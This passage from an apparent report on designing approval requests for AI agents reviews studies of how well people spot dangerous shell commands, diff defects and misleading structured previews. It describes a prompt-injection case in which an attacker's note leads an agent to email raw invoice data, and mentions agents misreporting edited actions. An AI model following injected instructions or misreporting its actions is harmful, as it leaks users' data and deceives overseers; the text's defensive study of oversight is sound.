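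Comparing commands is more useful than looking at the overall miss rate, because every command appeared under the same artificial conditions. Players seem to have reacted to familiar signs of danger such as `rm -rf` and `kill`. These signs are a fairly good guide when the damage would plainly be catastrophic, as with `rm -rf /`, but a poor one when a destructive-looking command has a harmless target, or when a familiar command reads a secret or starts hidden code.

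The danger of a command that reads a secret is especially easy to underestimate because the command changes nothing on the machine. But the secret enters the agent's context, and a later action could send it elsewhere. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. To follow that rule, they would have to recognise that `~/.aws/credentials` contains sensitive data, which the approval request may not make clear.

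### Making the literal text easier to read

The most established aid for readers is part-by-part annotation, which keeps the command intact and explains each part. Explainshell, a free website, matches each part of a command to the relevant passage in a collection of 29,761 Ubuntu manual pages, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Explainshell*. A similar tool works inside the terminal. Its output for `du -s * | sort -n | tail`, shown in ManKier's *Explaining Shell Commands in the Shell*, lists the three programs in order, marks the pipes between them, and explains that `-n` makes `sort` compare by numerical value.

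Some users want the approval request itself to explain the command. In *Add "Explain" to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a post on the forum for the coding tool Cursor, a user complains of having to stop and look up each part of a chained command elsewhere. They ask for a button that explains the programs and flags, the order of the steps, and the expected result. A respondent agrees that the existing screen shows why the agent has paused but not what the command does, and suggests pasting the command into a separate chat in the meantime.

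Annotating a shell command probably helps people understand it, although the best evidence comes from ordinary program code. *Ivie* (2024) tested short explanations anchored to parts of code that an AI model had just generated. With the explanations, programmers answered faster and got 90.2% of comprehension questions right, compared with 65.0% with the baseline tool. But the study didn't test whether they would notice a problem unprompted.

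*RACONTEUR* (2024) is closer to the subject but measures less. It describes an AI system that explains shell commands to security analysts. In the user study, 52 computer science students rated explanations of 20 malicious and 20 harmless commands. They found RACONTEUR more helpful than three general-purpose models for telling whether a command was malicious, and they liked its detailed layout and explicit warnings. But they never had to approve or refuse a command, so they may have felt more alert without getting better at telling malicious commands from harmless ones.

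An annotation taken from a manual also can't cover details that depend on the user's own files. It can explain that `npm run` starts a stored script, but not what this project's script contains. It can explain the star in `rm *.log`, but not which files the star will match.

Long-form flags are an easier improvement. `git commit --no-verify` does the same as `git commit -n`, but the reader can at least guess that it skips a check. The only evidence that long forms help is indirect. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues in which professional developers looked for defects in short pieces of code. They worked faster when names were full words than when they were single letters or abbreviations. The same is probably true of flags. The agent should propose the long form from the start, because if the screen translates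 the flags afterwards, the person no longer sees the exact text that will run. However, some programs have no long forms, including the version of `rm` that comes with macOS.

Highlighting risky patterns, which the Cursor user also suggested, could easily do more harm than good. Players of the browser game already noticed most obviously destructive commands, and they were too suspicious of `rm -rf dist/`. Colouring `rm -rf` red would probably make people refuse both more often, and it wouldn't draw attention to `npm run analyze`. A more useful highlighter would mark things readers tend to overlook, such as a redirection that overwrites a file, a path outside the project, or a command that starts a stored script.

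A highlighter would also need more than a list of dangerous commands to work from. shmulc cites a study of 1,709 lists used to block commands. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists, depending on the operation they were meant to prevent, missed at least one command that could perform it. On the researchers' test machine, blocking every way to read a file would have meant adding an average of 217 names to each list. A highlighter built on such a list would have the same gaps, and readers might assume that an uncoloured command was safe.

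The remaining option is to keep the command and add the facts it leaves out. Three of the people Horowitz and Heer interviewed already did a version of this by hand, putting `echo` in front of a potentially destructive command. For example, `echo rm *.log` prints the command with the names of the matching files filled in, and deletes nothing. But `echo` doesn't always prevent damage. `echo sort notes.txt > sorted.txt` still overwrites `sorted.txt`, because the shell carries out the redirection. In a chain, `echo` stops only the command directly after it from running, so `echo cd build && rm -rf *` prints `cd build` and then runs the deletion.

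Software could supply the same facts more safely. An approval request could list the matching files and the current folder below `rm *.log`, and print the stored script below `npm run analyze`. The players who missed that threat had the script on their screens, but they had to look for it in the agent's history under time pressure. Placing it directly below the command might have helped, though nobody seems to have tested this. It would work best for short scripts. If a script calls three others, the reader has much more code to review, and if it starts a compiled program, there may be no readable code to print for that program.

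## Code diffs

An approval request can show the whole of a proposed file edit, usually as a diff, because the proposal includes the new text. Programmers know diffs from code review, in which one developer reads another's changes before they become part of a project. Researchers have run many experiments on code review, so there is better evidence about what people miss in diffs than about what they miss in shell commands.

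### How software computes a diff

Suppose a shop has a five-line Python function that sets a customer's discount from their membership level. Customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, and customers at level 5 or above should get 25%. An agent proposes this edit:

```diff
 def discount(level):
     rate = 0
-    if level >= 2: rate = 0.10
+    if level > 2: rate = 0.10
     if level >= 5: rate = 0.25
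     return rate
```

A code diff marks lines removed from the old version with a minus sign and lines added in the new version with a plus sign. Unmarked lines are in both. Most tools also colour removed lines red and added lines green. A diff that shows both versions in a single column is called a unified diff. Other tools put the two versions side by side. By default, Git shows up to three unchanged lines on either side of each change and leaves out the rest.

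A diff isn't a record of how the agent edited the file. Software computes it by comparing the current version with the proposed one and finding their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Let L(i, j) be the length of that list for the first i lines of the old version and the first j lines of the new one. L is 0 if i or j is 0. Otherwise:

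L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if old line i and new line j are identical

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), if they differ

The software can fill in a table of these values and trace back through it to find the shared lines. Git's default method reaches much the same result with less computation. In the example, the two versions share four lines, so the software marks the remaining old line as removed and the remaining new line as added.

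This method treats two lines as either identical or different, so deleting one equals sign shows up as a replacement of the whole line. The method also can't represent a move. If the agent had swapped the two `if` lines instead, the diff would show one of them removed and an identical line added nearby. The choice of line is arbitrary, because keeping either one gives a common subsequence of four lines. The swap would introduce no new text, but customers at level 5 and above would get 10% instead of 25%, because the line that runs second overwrites the rate.

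### What a diff guarantees and what it leaves out

A complete diff includes every changed character of the edited file, because the old file and the diff are enough to reconstruct the new file exactly. No summary can guarantee this. The guarantee doesn't cover other files, and a file that a shell command will rewrite has no diff unless software first runs the command on a copy.

The reader still has to work out what the change will do. The diff above shows that customers at level 2 will lose their discount, but not how many customers that is, or how the unchanged code that calls `discount` will handle a rate of zero.

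The size of a diff is a poor guide to its effects. In a script that deletes old backups every night, changing `keep_days = 30` to `keep_days = 3` removes one character, and the next run deletes nearly four weeks of backups. If an agent replaces tabs with spaces at the start of every line in a 2,000-line Java file, the diff has 4,000 marked lines, but the program behaves as before.

Git has a setting that ignores changes in spacing, which would hide all of the 4,000 lines. But the setting isn't safe for every language. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition, so the setting would also hide an edit that moves a delete command out of the `if` that controlled whether it ran.

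A diff also can't mark a line that should be there and isn't. An experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) used such a defect. The Java code multiplies a shipping cost by a factor that depends on the country, and each country's instructions should end with `break`. The UK's `break` is missing, so the program applies the UK factor of 1.27 and then the default factor of 2 as well. A British customer therefore pays twice the correct shipping cost.

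### How often reviewers find defects

In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to five short Java files, displayed as side-by-side diffs. The researchers didn't tell them that two of the files contained defects. One defect was the missing `break`, and the other was a missing equals sign that denied customers at level 2 their discount, as in the example above.

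The researchers varied which of the two defective files came first and which last. When the file with the missing equals sign came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. For the missing `break`, 26 of 50 (52%) found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. More than 70% thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it.

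These people were probably more careful than average, because the researchers excluded anyone who left no comments and finished in under ten minutes. Even so, 30 of the 106 found neither defect.

Position seems to matter less in large collections of real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests, or sets of changes submitted for review. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Even this small gap may not be due to reviewers' attention, because review tools usually list files alphabetically, and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways.

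The evidence on the size of a change is stronger. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, asked 50 people, 46 of them professionals, to review one small and two large changes to an open-source program. The researchers had added defects to all three. Participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

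Those averages could simply mean that the large changes contained harder defects, so the researchers also compared defects of one type, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 76% of participants found this defect. One of the large changes contained two such defects, and between 32% and 40% found each. The small change always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference, but participants did about equally well on these defects whether they saw the large change second or third.

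Baum and colleagues also tested participants' working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. People with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that require a reader to combine information from separate parts of the code (a correlation of 0.24). For other defects, the correlation was practically zero. Showing the relevant pieces of code next to each other might therefore help reviewers find the first kind of defect, but it probably wouldn't help them notice a wrong number on a single line.

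People also overlook problems they aren't looking for. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 participants 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a website. The code had two security flaws. It could write a user's password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were asked to focus on security, with or without a checklist.

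| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a very large difference. The checklists added no significant improvement, although both had items that covered the two flaws. Participants had to identify the flaw itself, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the result, as it could with a red banner on every request. They may still have raised more false alarms.

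One participant who missed the logged password had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". An instruction to look for security problems can correct that, but it can't do much for people who don't know that MD5 is weak. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason participants gave for missing the use of MD5.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) shows that reviewers find a familiar flaw much more often than an unfamiliar one, even when both come from failing to check user input. Of 80 reviewers, 52 found a textbook SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Only 14 of 66 found a less well-known flaw, in which the code didn't check a quantity that the user supplied. Those who had missed their flaw were then told that the code contained a vulnerability. After that, 13 of the remaining 28 found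 the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the other flaw.

An approval request could include a similar instruction, such as "Check what this edit writes to the log". But the participants in these experiments read their instructions once, before a single review. People may soon start to skip a line that appears on every request.

Someone approving an agent's edits might do better or worse than these reviewers. A single edit is often much smaller than the changes in the experiments, which should help. But the approver may spend seconds on it rather than minutes, and has usually just approved a series of edits that were fine.

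There is also some evidence that poor review doesn't always lead to more repairs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined pull requests at one company. Developers submitted a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This evidence is weak because the study couldn't establish whether a fix changed the same files as the earlier pull request.

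### Reviewing code compared with writing it

People who approve an agent's diffs may also end up knowing less about their own program, which could make later diffs harder to judge. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files, showed the edits as diffs they could accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

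Afterwards, the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code. They could see only the snippets that the questions included. The researchers hadn't told them to expect a test.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
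| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users completed more of the game's requirements than chatbot users but understood their code less well, despite having both diffs and summaries. The gap was largest for recognising their own code, which is unsurprising because the chatbot users had typed much of theirs. Agent users were also worse at explaining what code was for, which is more worrying.

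The last question is closest to what an approver does, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but scores of about 75% left plenty of room for a difference. With only 27 people in each group, the study could also have missed a fairly large one. It had no planted harmful edits, so it doesn't show whether the agent users would have approved them.

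Students' average scores on the questions also differed by how they handled the agent's edits. Those who at least once accepted changes automatically, by sending another prompt without responding to the diff, averaged 62%. Those who at least once clicked "Accept" for individual files averaged 78%. Clicking "Accept All" was the most common response, and students who did so averaged 66%.

This comparison is weak evidence that file-by-file review improves understanding. Only six students accepted changes automatically and seven accepted files individually, and a student who did both counted in both groups. The students who accepted files individually had also scored higher on a test of web programming before the task (71% compared with 60%). The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for those scores, but students who cared more about understanding the code may have chosen to go through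 it file by file. The file-by-file group's average score for understanding was still below that of the chatbot users, about 84%.

Some students felt no need to review the changes because they could preview the website. Previewing is a sensible way to check whether a game works. It is less useful for an edit whose effects don't appear on the page, such as one that writes a password to a log, and it comes too late if running the new code causes damage.

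### Alternatives to the line diff

A syntax-tree diff compares the structure of the code instead of its lines. The software parses both versions into trees, in which a condition, for instance, has branches for its operator and the two values it compares. It then matches corresponding parts and lists what the edit added, removed, changed or moved. For the discount function, it would report that one operator changed from `>=` to `>`. If the agent had swapped the two `if` lines, it could report a move.

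This also deals with the reformatted Java file, because the spacing at the start of a line isn't part of Java's tree. In Python, indentation does affect the tree, so a deletion that moved out of its `if` would still appear. But the software needs a parser for each language and can't build a proper tree from a file with broken syntax. A changed number, such as the one in `keep_days = 3`, is also as easy to overlook in a tree as in a line.

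A refactoring-aware diff recognises common reorganisations that shouldn't change what a program does, such as renaming a function or moving it to another file. If an agent renames `discount` in 40 files, a line diff shows at least 40 replaced lines. A refactoring-aware diff could show one entry, "renamed `discount` to `get_discount`", so the reader can concentrate on the other changes. But the reader then relies on the software to recognise the renaming correctly. If another program calls the function by its old name, the entry may look complete even though that program stops working. The line diff should therefore remain one click away.

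Another option is to group changes by purpose. An agent that fixes a bug, renames a function and reformats a file in one go could submit three diffs instead of one. Baum and colleagues describe two earlier user studies of splitting changes this way. One had positive results, and the other found that splitting can improve understanding of the code. Better understanding doesn't necessarily mean that people find more defects, but the results for small changes give some reason to expect that they will.

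Less evidence supports merely putting related changes next to each other. Rahman and colleagues describe a survey of 1,355 developers in which only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to list files. But when Baum and colleagues tested orders that kept related changes together, the results were inconclusive. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the supposedly better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but individual results varied so much that the difference may have been due to chance. About half the participants found the worse order more complicated, while a quarter thought the better one was.

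### AI-written summaries of changes

Many coding agents add a short summary to a diff. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether such summaries change which defects reviewers find. The available studies measure how fast reviewers work, what they prefer and which changes they accept.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded to AI-written pull requests and finished with them sooner when the descriptions were clearly structured. The changes in those pull requests may have been simpler or better, and faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) found interest among developers at a Swedish company in automatic summaries of complex changes, along with concerns about false alarms and trust.

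Explanations seem to affect which changes people accept. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 125 people, mostly master's students, two possible fixes for each of four security flaws and asked which they would use. Participants favoured fixes that clearly explained how they removed the flaw. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one fix and an AI model the other, although AI models had written both. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human fix, so their decisions depended partly on who they thought had written the code. A later section covers whether persuasive explanations make people accept wrong proposals.

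Extra AI-written material can also take up reviewers' time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which an AI model turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. Reviews took longer, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking the suggestions too. When the researchers collapsed the suggestions by default for reviewers, the delay disappeared. A summary is quicker to read than code, but a careful reviewer still has to check it against the diff.

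A summary might be more useful if it told the reader what to examine. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analysed 80,000 pull requests. They found that a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted predicted whether reviewers engaged with the change and accepted it better than any other element of the description. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Braz and colleagues' finding that people spot more security flaws when asked to look for them.

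Comments about specific problems may help for the same reason. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested the effect of showing reviewers an existing comment about a bug. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, the comment didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them of kinds they don't usually look for.

An agent's summary of its own edit is less likely to contain such a warning. If the agent drops an equals sign by mistake, it will probably describe the code it meant to write: "Gives customers at levels 2 to 4 a 10% discount." The summary would be wrong, but a reader could find the mistake by comparing it with the code.

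In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, 54 of the 106 participants missed a defect even though a comment directly above the faulty function correctly stated that customers at levels 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount. The comment may have helped some of the others find the defect, but the experiment had no version without the comment for comparison.

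## Structured previews

A diff can only show changes to text. When an agent proposes to send an email, buy something or change who can open a file, software can instead show a structured preview, which lists the call's arguments in labelled fields. Here are three invented calls as a harness might receive them:

```
send_email(to=["dana@harbor-audit.example"], bcc=["ops@northlake.example"],
           subject="Q3 totals", body="Hi Dana, ...", attachments=["f_81c2"])
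place_order(sku="40417", qty=2, unit_price=4900, currency="USD",
            renew="P1M", ship_to="addr_2")
set_mode(path="/srv/payroll.csv", mode="0646")
```

And here are the same calls as fields:

| Action | Fields |
|---|---|
| Send email | To: Dana Reyes (dana@harbor-audit.example). Bcc: ops@northlake.example. Subject: Q3 totals. Message: "Hi Dana, ..." Attachment: q3-totals.xlsx |
| Place order | Item: printer ink. Quantity: 2. Price: $49.00 each, $98.00 in total. Renews: every month. Deliver to: main office |
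| Change file permissions | File: /srv/payroll.csv. Owner: can read and change. Group: can read. Everyone else: can read and change |

The fields contain nearly the same facts as the calls, but they take much less knowledge to read. To understand the raw calls, a person has to know that the shop counts prices in cents, that `P1M` means one month, and that the last digit of `0646` controls what everyone else on the machine can do with the file. With the more usual `0644`, other people could read the payroll but not change it.

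A consequence description would also predict what could happen after the call. It might name the people with accounts on that machine, who could now alter their own salaries. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because even for a structured preview the software has to look up the name of file `f_81c2` and multiply to get $98.00, but these steps only translate the call.

### Choosing, merging and hiding fields

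Showing every argument may overwhelm the reader. *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor, 2013) describes this problem with P3P, a format in which websites could state their privacy practices for browsers to read. Cranor's group first tried to fit every element of a P3P policy into one table, which users found overwhelming. A later version, modelled on nutrition labels, merged six kinds of data recipient into two columns and left out recipients that almost every site has.

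Merging fields can change their meaning. P3P also had a compact form that combined all of a site's data types and uses. A site that shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details to itself could only state that it collected both and shared both. Similarly, suppose an agent proposed two emails, one sending totals to the auditor and one sending salaries to the payroll manager. A preview that listed only two recipients and two attachments would not show who would get which attachment.

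If a preview always leaves out a field because its value is nearly always the same, people won't see the exceptions. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for how cryptocurrency wallets display transactions, offers two better rules. A wallet can hide a field but raise an error if its value isn't on a list of expected ones, or it can show the field only when the value is unexpected. Under the second rule, an email preview could show the Bcc line only when it contains an address.

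Designers often collapse details instead of removing them, as Cloudscape's guidelines do with parameters, but many people will probably never expand them. In *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, Lin, Birrell and Juneja (2023) interviewed 12 Android and 12 iPhone users about the labels that show what data an app collects. Most of the Android users missed critical information because they didn't expand the sections that contained it. Cranor's group similarly found that readers of layered privacy notices, which have a short top page and links to the full policy, couldn't tell when they needed to click through. The facts that would change the decision, such as the ink order's total and monthly renewal, therefore have to be visible without expanding anything.

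Previews also cut off lists and long values. When an app collects four or more categories of data, Android's short label names two and gives the number of others. An email preview that read "To: Dana Reyes +3 others" would be a poor basis for approval because it hides three of the recipients. Wallets often shorten an account address to a form like `0x5aAe...eAed`. The eight visible characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for an attacker to generate addresses until one matches those characters.

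An empty field can be informative too. Android's label states when an app collects no data of a certain kind, while Apple's leaves that group out, and Lin and colleagues found the explicit statement more noticeable. "Bcc: none" is likewise clearer than a missing line. Defaults are harder to show because an argument the agent leaves out isn't necessarily empty. If the agent omits `renew`, the shop may apply its own default, which could be a subscription, but a preview built only from the supplied arguments would have no renewal line. The software would have to know the shop's default and show it, preferably marked as a default.

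### Names in place of identifiers

Hardly anyone can judge whether `f_81c2` is the right file, so a preview normally needs names. But a name is only as reliable as the lookup that produced it. The user may know two people called Dana, and a stranger can choose any display name. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a worthless token whose creator named it "USDT", after a popular cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. They recommend that wallets show the name together with its source and the full address.

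Software that builds a sentence out of field values also lets attackers insert misleading words into it. If a token is named "USDT to vitalik.eth", a wallet could display "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth to 0x123…". An attacker could mislead an agent's user in the same way with a file called "totals.xlsx (checked by Dana)". Showing each value in a separate field makes this harder, because the extra words then appear under "Attachment", where they look out of place.

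### Editing a field before approval

Some products let the user correct a field instead of refusing the whole action. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, the documentation for a workplace AI product, describes a first panel that shows the target app, the record if known, and a short description of the plan. For supported actions, such as updating a customer record, clicking Allow opens an editable preview, and the product saves nothing until the user has had a chance to review the preview.

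However, Google and Microsoft actions that create documents, emails or spreadsheets have no such preview, so clicking Allow runs them immediately. A user who has learned from customer records that Allow shows the details first could easily approve a document too soon. They can correct the document afterwards, but not an email that has already been sent.

Edits can also leave the rest of an action out of date. If the user changes the recipient from Dana to Lee, the message still begins "Hi Dana". If the harness doesn't pass the edit on to the model, as in Anthropic's developer kit, the agent may also misreport what it did. For example, it may propose buying two cartridges and later report that it bought two, even though the user had changed the number to one.

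### From blind signing to clear signing

Cryptocurrency wallets have had this problem for longer, and mistakes are costly because transactions can't be reversed. A wallet holds the owner's private key. When a website requests a payment or a permission, the wallet asks the owner to approve the request before signing it with the key.

The owner often couldn't read the request. On Ethereum, the blockchain for which developers wrote the standards described here, the data for a simple token transfer is `0xa9059cbb`, a code for the transfer function, followed by 128 hexadecimal digits for the recipient and amount. Some requests showed only a hash, a short code computed from the message. Snake Charmers' *web3.py Patterns*, a tutorial for developers, warns against signing an obscure hash in isolation, because nobody can tell by looking whether it stands for a harmless message or lets an attacker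 move the owner's tokens. Approving unreadable data is called blind signing.

Ethereum's *EIP 712* replaced strings of bytes with typed, structured data in messages that the owner signs outside the blockchain. A wallet could then show a recipient, an amount and a deadline as separate fields. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, calls this a step forward but not enough. The fields still had names chosen by programmers, and a bare integer could be an amount, a percentage or a date. A permission to spend without limit could appear as a 78-digit number.

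ERC-7730 adds the missing information. An app's developer writes a descriptor, a file that specifies how wallets should display each of the app's functions. For a transfer, the wallet first checks that the descriptor applies to this function and this contract (the blockchain program that will carry out the transfer). It then decodes the data, uses the token's number of decimal places to turn `100000000` into "100 USDT", replaces the address with a trusted name if there is one, and labels the results "Amount" and "To". If a spending limit exceeds a threshold set in the descriptor, the wallet shows "Unlimited" instead of the number. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, emphasises that this process, called clear signing, changes only the display, not the transaction. Some wallets also simulate a transaction to predict its effects, which makes the preview a consequence description.

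The owner now has to trust the descriptor as well as the wallet. Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers could place misleading descriptors in the registries that wallets use. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* also points out that it isn't easy to extend the standard to millions of contracts. When a wallet has no matching descriptor, it should show "Unknown function" with the raw arguments. The owner likewise has to trust whoever labels an agent's tools. A shop's developer knows best what `renew` does, but a dishonest one could label it "Priority service".

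### Whether people notice a wrong value

*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) surveyed 50 wallet users, of whom 78% reported checking the amount and 71% the recipient. An older experiment on online banking suggests that checking often fails. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied a system in which the bank texts the customer the details of a transfer along with a code, which the customer is supposed to enter only if the details match what they typed. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of participants failed to notice when half the digits of the destination account had changed. When only one digit in eight had changed, 61% of the altered transfers went through.

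A thief would rarely control an account whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit, but a copying mistake could produce such a number. The labels gave these customers all the information they needed, but they still had to compare the numbers, a tedious task that software does better. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone photograph the computer screen and compare the numbers. For an agent, the harness could check the account number in the call against the one in the user's message.

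Noticing a value doesn't always change the decision either. Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated wallet screens, including an ordinary request for permission to spend their tokens and an unlimited one. Participants rated the unlimited request much riskier (4.3 compared with 2.9 out of 5), but they signed it almost as often (40% compared with 43%).

The main experiment compared an ordinary wallet screen with a decoded one, which added a plain-language summary, highlighted the important fields, and marked the request as low, medium or high risk in green, yellow or red. The table shows the share of participants who signed each request.

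| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | Decoded screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or exchange tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited permission to spend | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Both high-risk requests used EIP-712's typed fields, and about a third of people signed them on the ordinary screen. The decoded screen made people better at telling high-risk requests from low-risk ones, not just more cautious. If the high-risk requests count as harmful and the two low-risk ones as harmless, d′ (sensitivity) rises from about 0.6 to 2.3, while c (response bias) stays close to zero.

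The improvement is very large, but the experiment doesn't show that better fields caused it. Participants mentioned the coloured risk labels most often, and someone could have done well by reading only those. The experiment didn't test the effect of wrong labels, though one participant worried that a mistake "would be worse than no explanation". The reported figures are also inconsistent, because Qin and Duan give 64 people per group but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

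### Experiments on standardised labels

Research on privacy policies offers some evidence about labelled fields without coloured verdicts. Cranor reports that people found information faster and more accurately in the privacy nutrition label than in ordinary policies, partly because each item was always in the same place. However, noticing that an item is wrong is harder than finding it. Other standard formats did less well. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested several with 749 people, who didn't reliably understand any of them. Layered notices made people faster but less accurate.

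In its guide to making online terms easier to understand, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research organisation, lists summary tables among the techniques with mixed evidence. It is more confident about presenting key terms as frequently asked questions. That format might suit approval requests, where "Who will be able to open this file?" is probably clearer than "Access scope".

App labels can also be wrong, because developers fill them in themselves. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,102 iPhone apps in which 67% of labels were inconsistent with what the app did. A structured preview avoids this if the harness copies the values from the call that will run. If the agent fills in the form separately, the fields look just as official but may not match the call.

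### When every field is correct

Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which even a perfect preview fails. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and says that the external auditor should receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and asks to email that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the attachment really is called `report.csv`.

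In a second session, the agent could ignore the attacker's instructions, save only the totals in `report.csv`, and then propose exactly the same call. A preview made solely from the call's arguments would be the same in both sessions, however the designer labeled, reordered, enlarged or highlighted them. Reviewers who saw only the preview could not tell the two proposals apart, so their d′ for this pair would be zero, regardless of their expertise or care.

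Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the proposal to earlier events. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from the call alone, so a clear "To" field can be enough. Their experiment included both kinds, and people who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of harmful proposals.

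Opening the attachment would expose the problem here, because the raw rows are in the file. But a file's contents don't always show where they came from. Suppose the user had told the agent to leave one supplier's confidential invoices out of the totals. If the file contained only a single sum, the reviewer couldn't tell whether it included those invoices. To catch a violation, the reviewer would need the user's original restriction and a record of which invoices went into the sum, and the call's arguments include neither.

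## Describing consequences instead of mechanics

The arguments of a tool call describe how an agent will act. The person approving the call usually cares more about what it will change, which can be hard to work out from the arguments.

Suppose an agent proposes to run `git reset --hard`. Git saves versions of a project as commits, and this command returns the files it tracks to the latest one. An approval request could describe the mechanics ("Runs `git reset --hard`") or the consequence ("Discards your uncommitted changes to four files").

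Even an expert can't work out the consequence from the command alone, because it depends on the state of the folder. If nobody has edited anything since the last commit, the command changes nothing. If the user has been writing code all morning without committing, the command deletes that work, and Git usually can't restore it because it never saved a copy.

Before asking a person to approve `git reset --hard`, software could check for uncommitted changes by running `git status`, which lists the changed files without altering them. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the tool instructions for a harness that runs `git status` without prompting anyone. The same harness rejects `git reset --hard` based on the command's text, whether or not any changes would be lost.

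"Discards your uncommitted changes to four files" should also name the files and, if possible, who last changed each one. Discarding the edits is sensible if the agent made them ten minutes ago and is starting again, but if the user made them, the user loses their work.

Other commands have the same gap between mechanics and consequence. The consequences in the table are invented.

| Mechanics | Consequence | What it depends on |
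|---|---|---|
| `git push --force origin main` | Removes two of Priya's commits from the team's shared branch | What colleagues have pushed since the agent last looked |
| `crontab new.txt` | Replaces your three scheduled tasks with one | The tasks already scheduled |
| `cp -r src/. staging/` | Overwrites 12 files in `staging/` and adds three | The files already in `staging/` |
| `pwd` | Changes nothing and prints the current folder | Almost nothing |

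A description of the consequence can also be much shorter than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies 290 public reports of agents misusing files. One of its examples is a request to replace the word "hello" in a file. The coding agent Codex asks the user to approve a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The effect can be described in one line, with the file's name and its text before and after the change.

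Consequences lead to further consequences, so a description has to stop somewhere. A sensible place is the last effect the software has evidence for. For example, deleting a configuration file may prevent a website from starting, and a shop may then lose its weekend sales. The software can establish that the file will disappear, and perhaps that the website reads it at startup, but the lost sales are a guess.

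### Kinds of consequence

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) classifies what can happen when an agent operates a phone into 35 categories in ten groups, based on workshops with 12 experts. An approval request doesn't need that many distinctions, but it needs more than a list of changed files.

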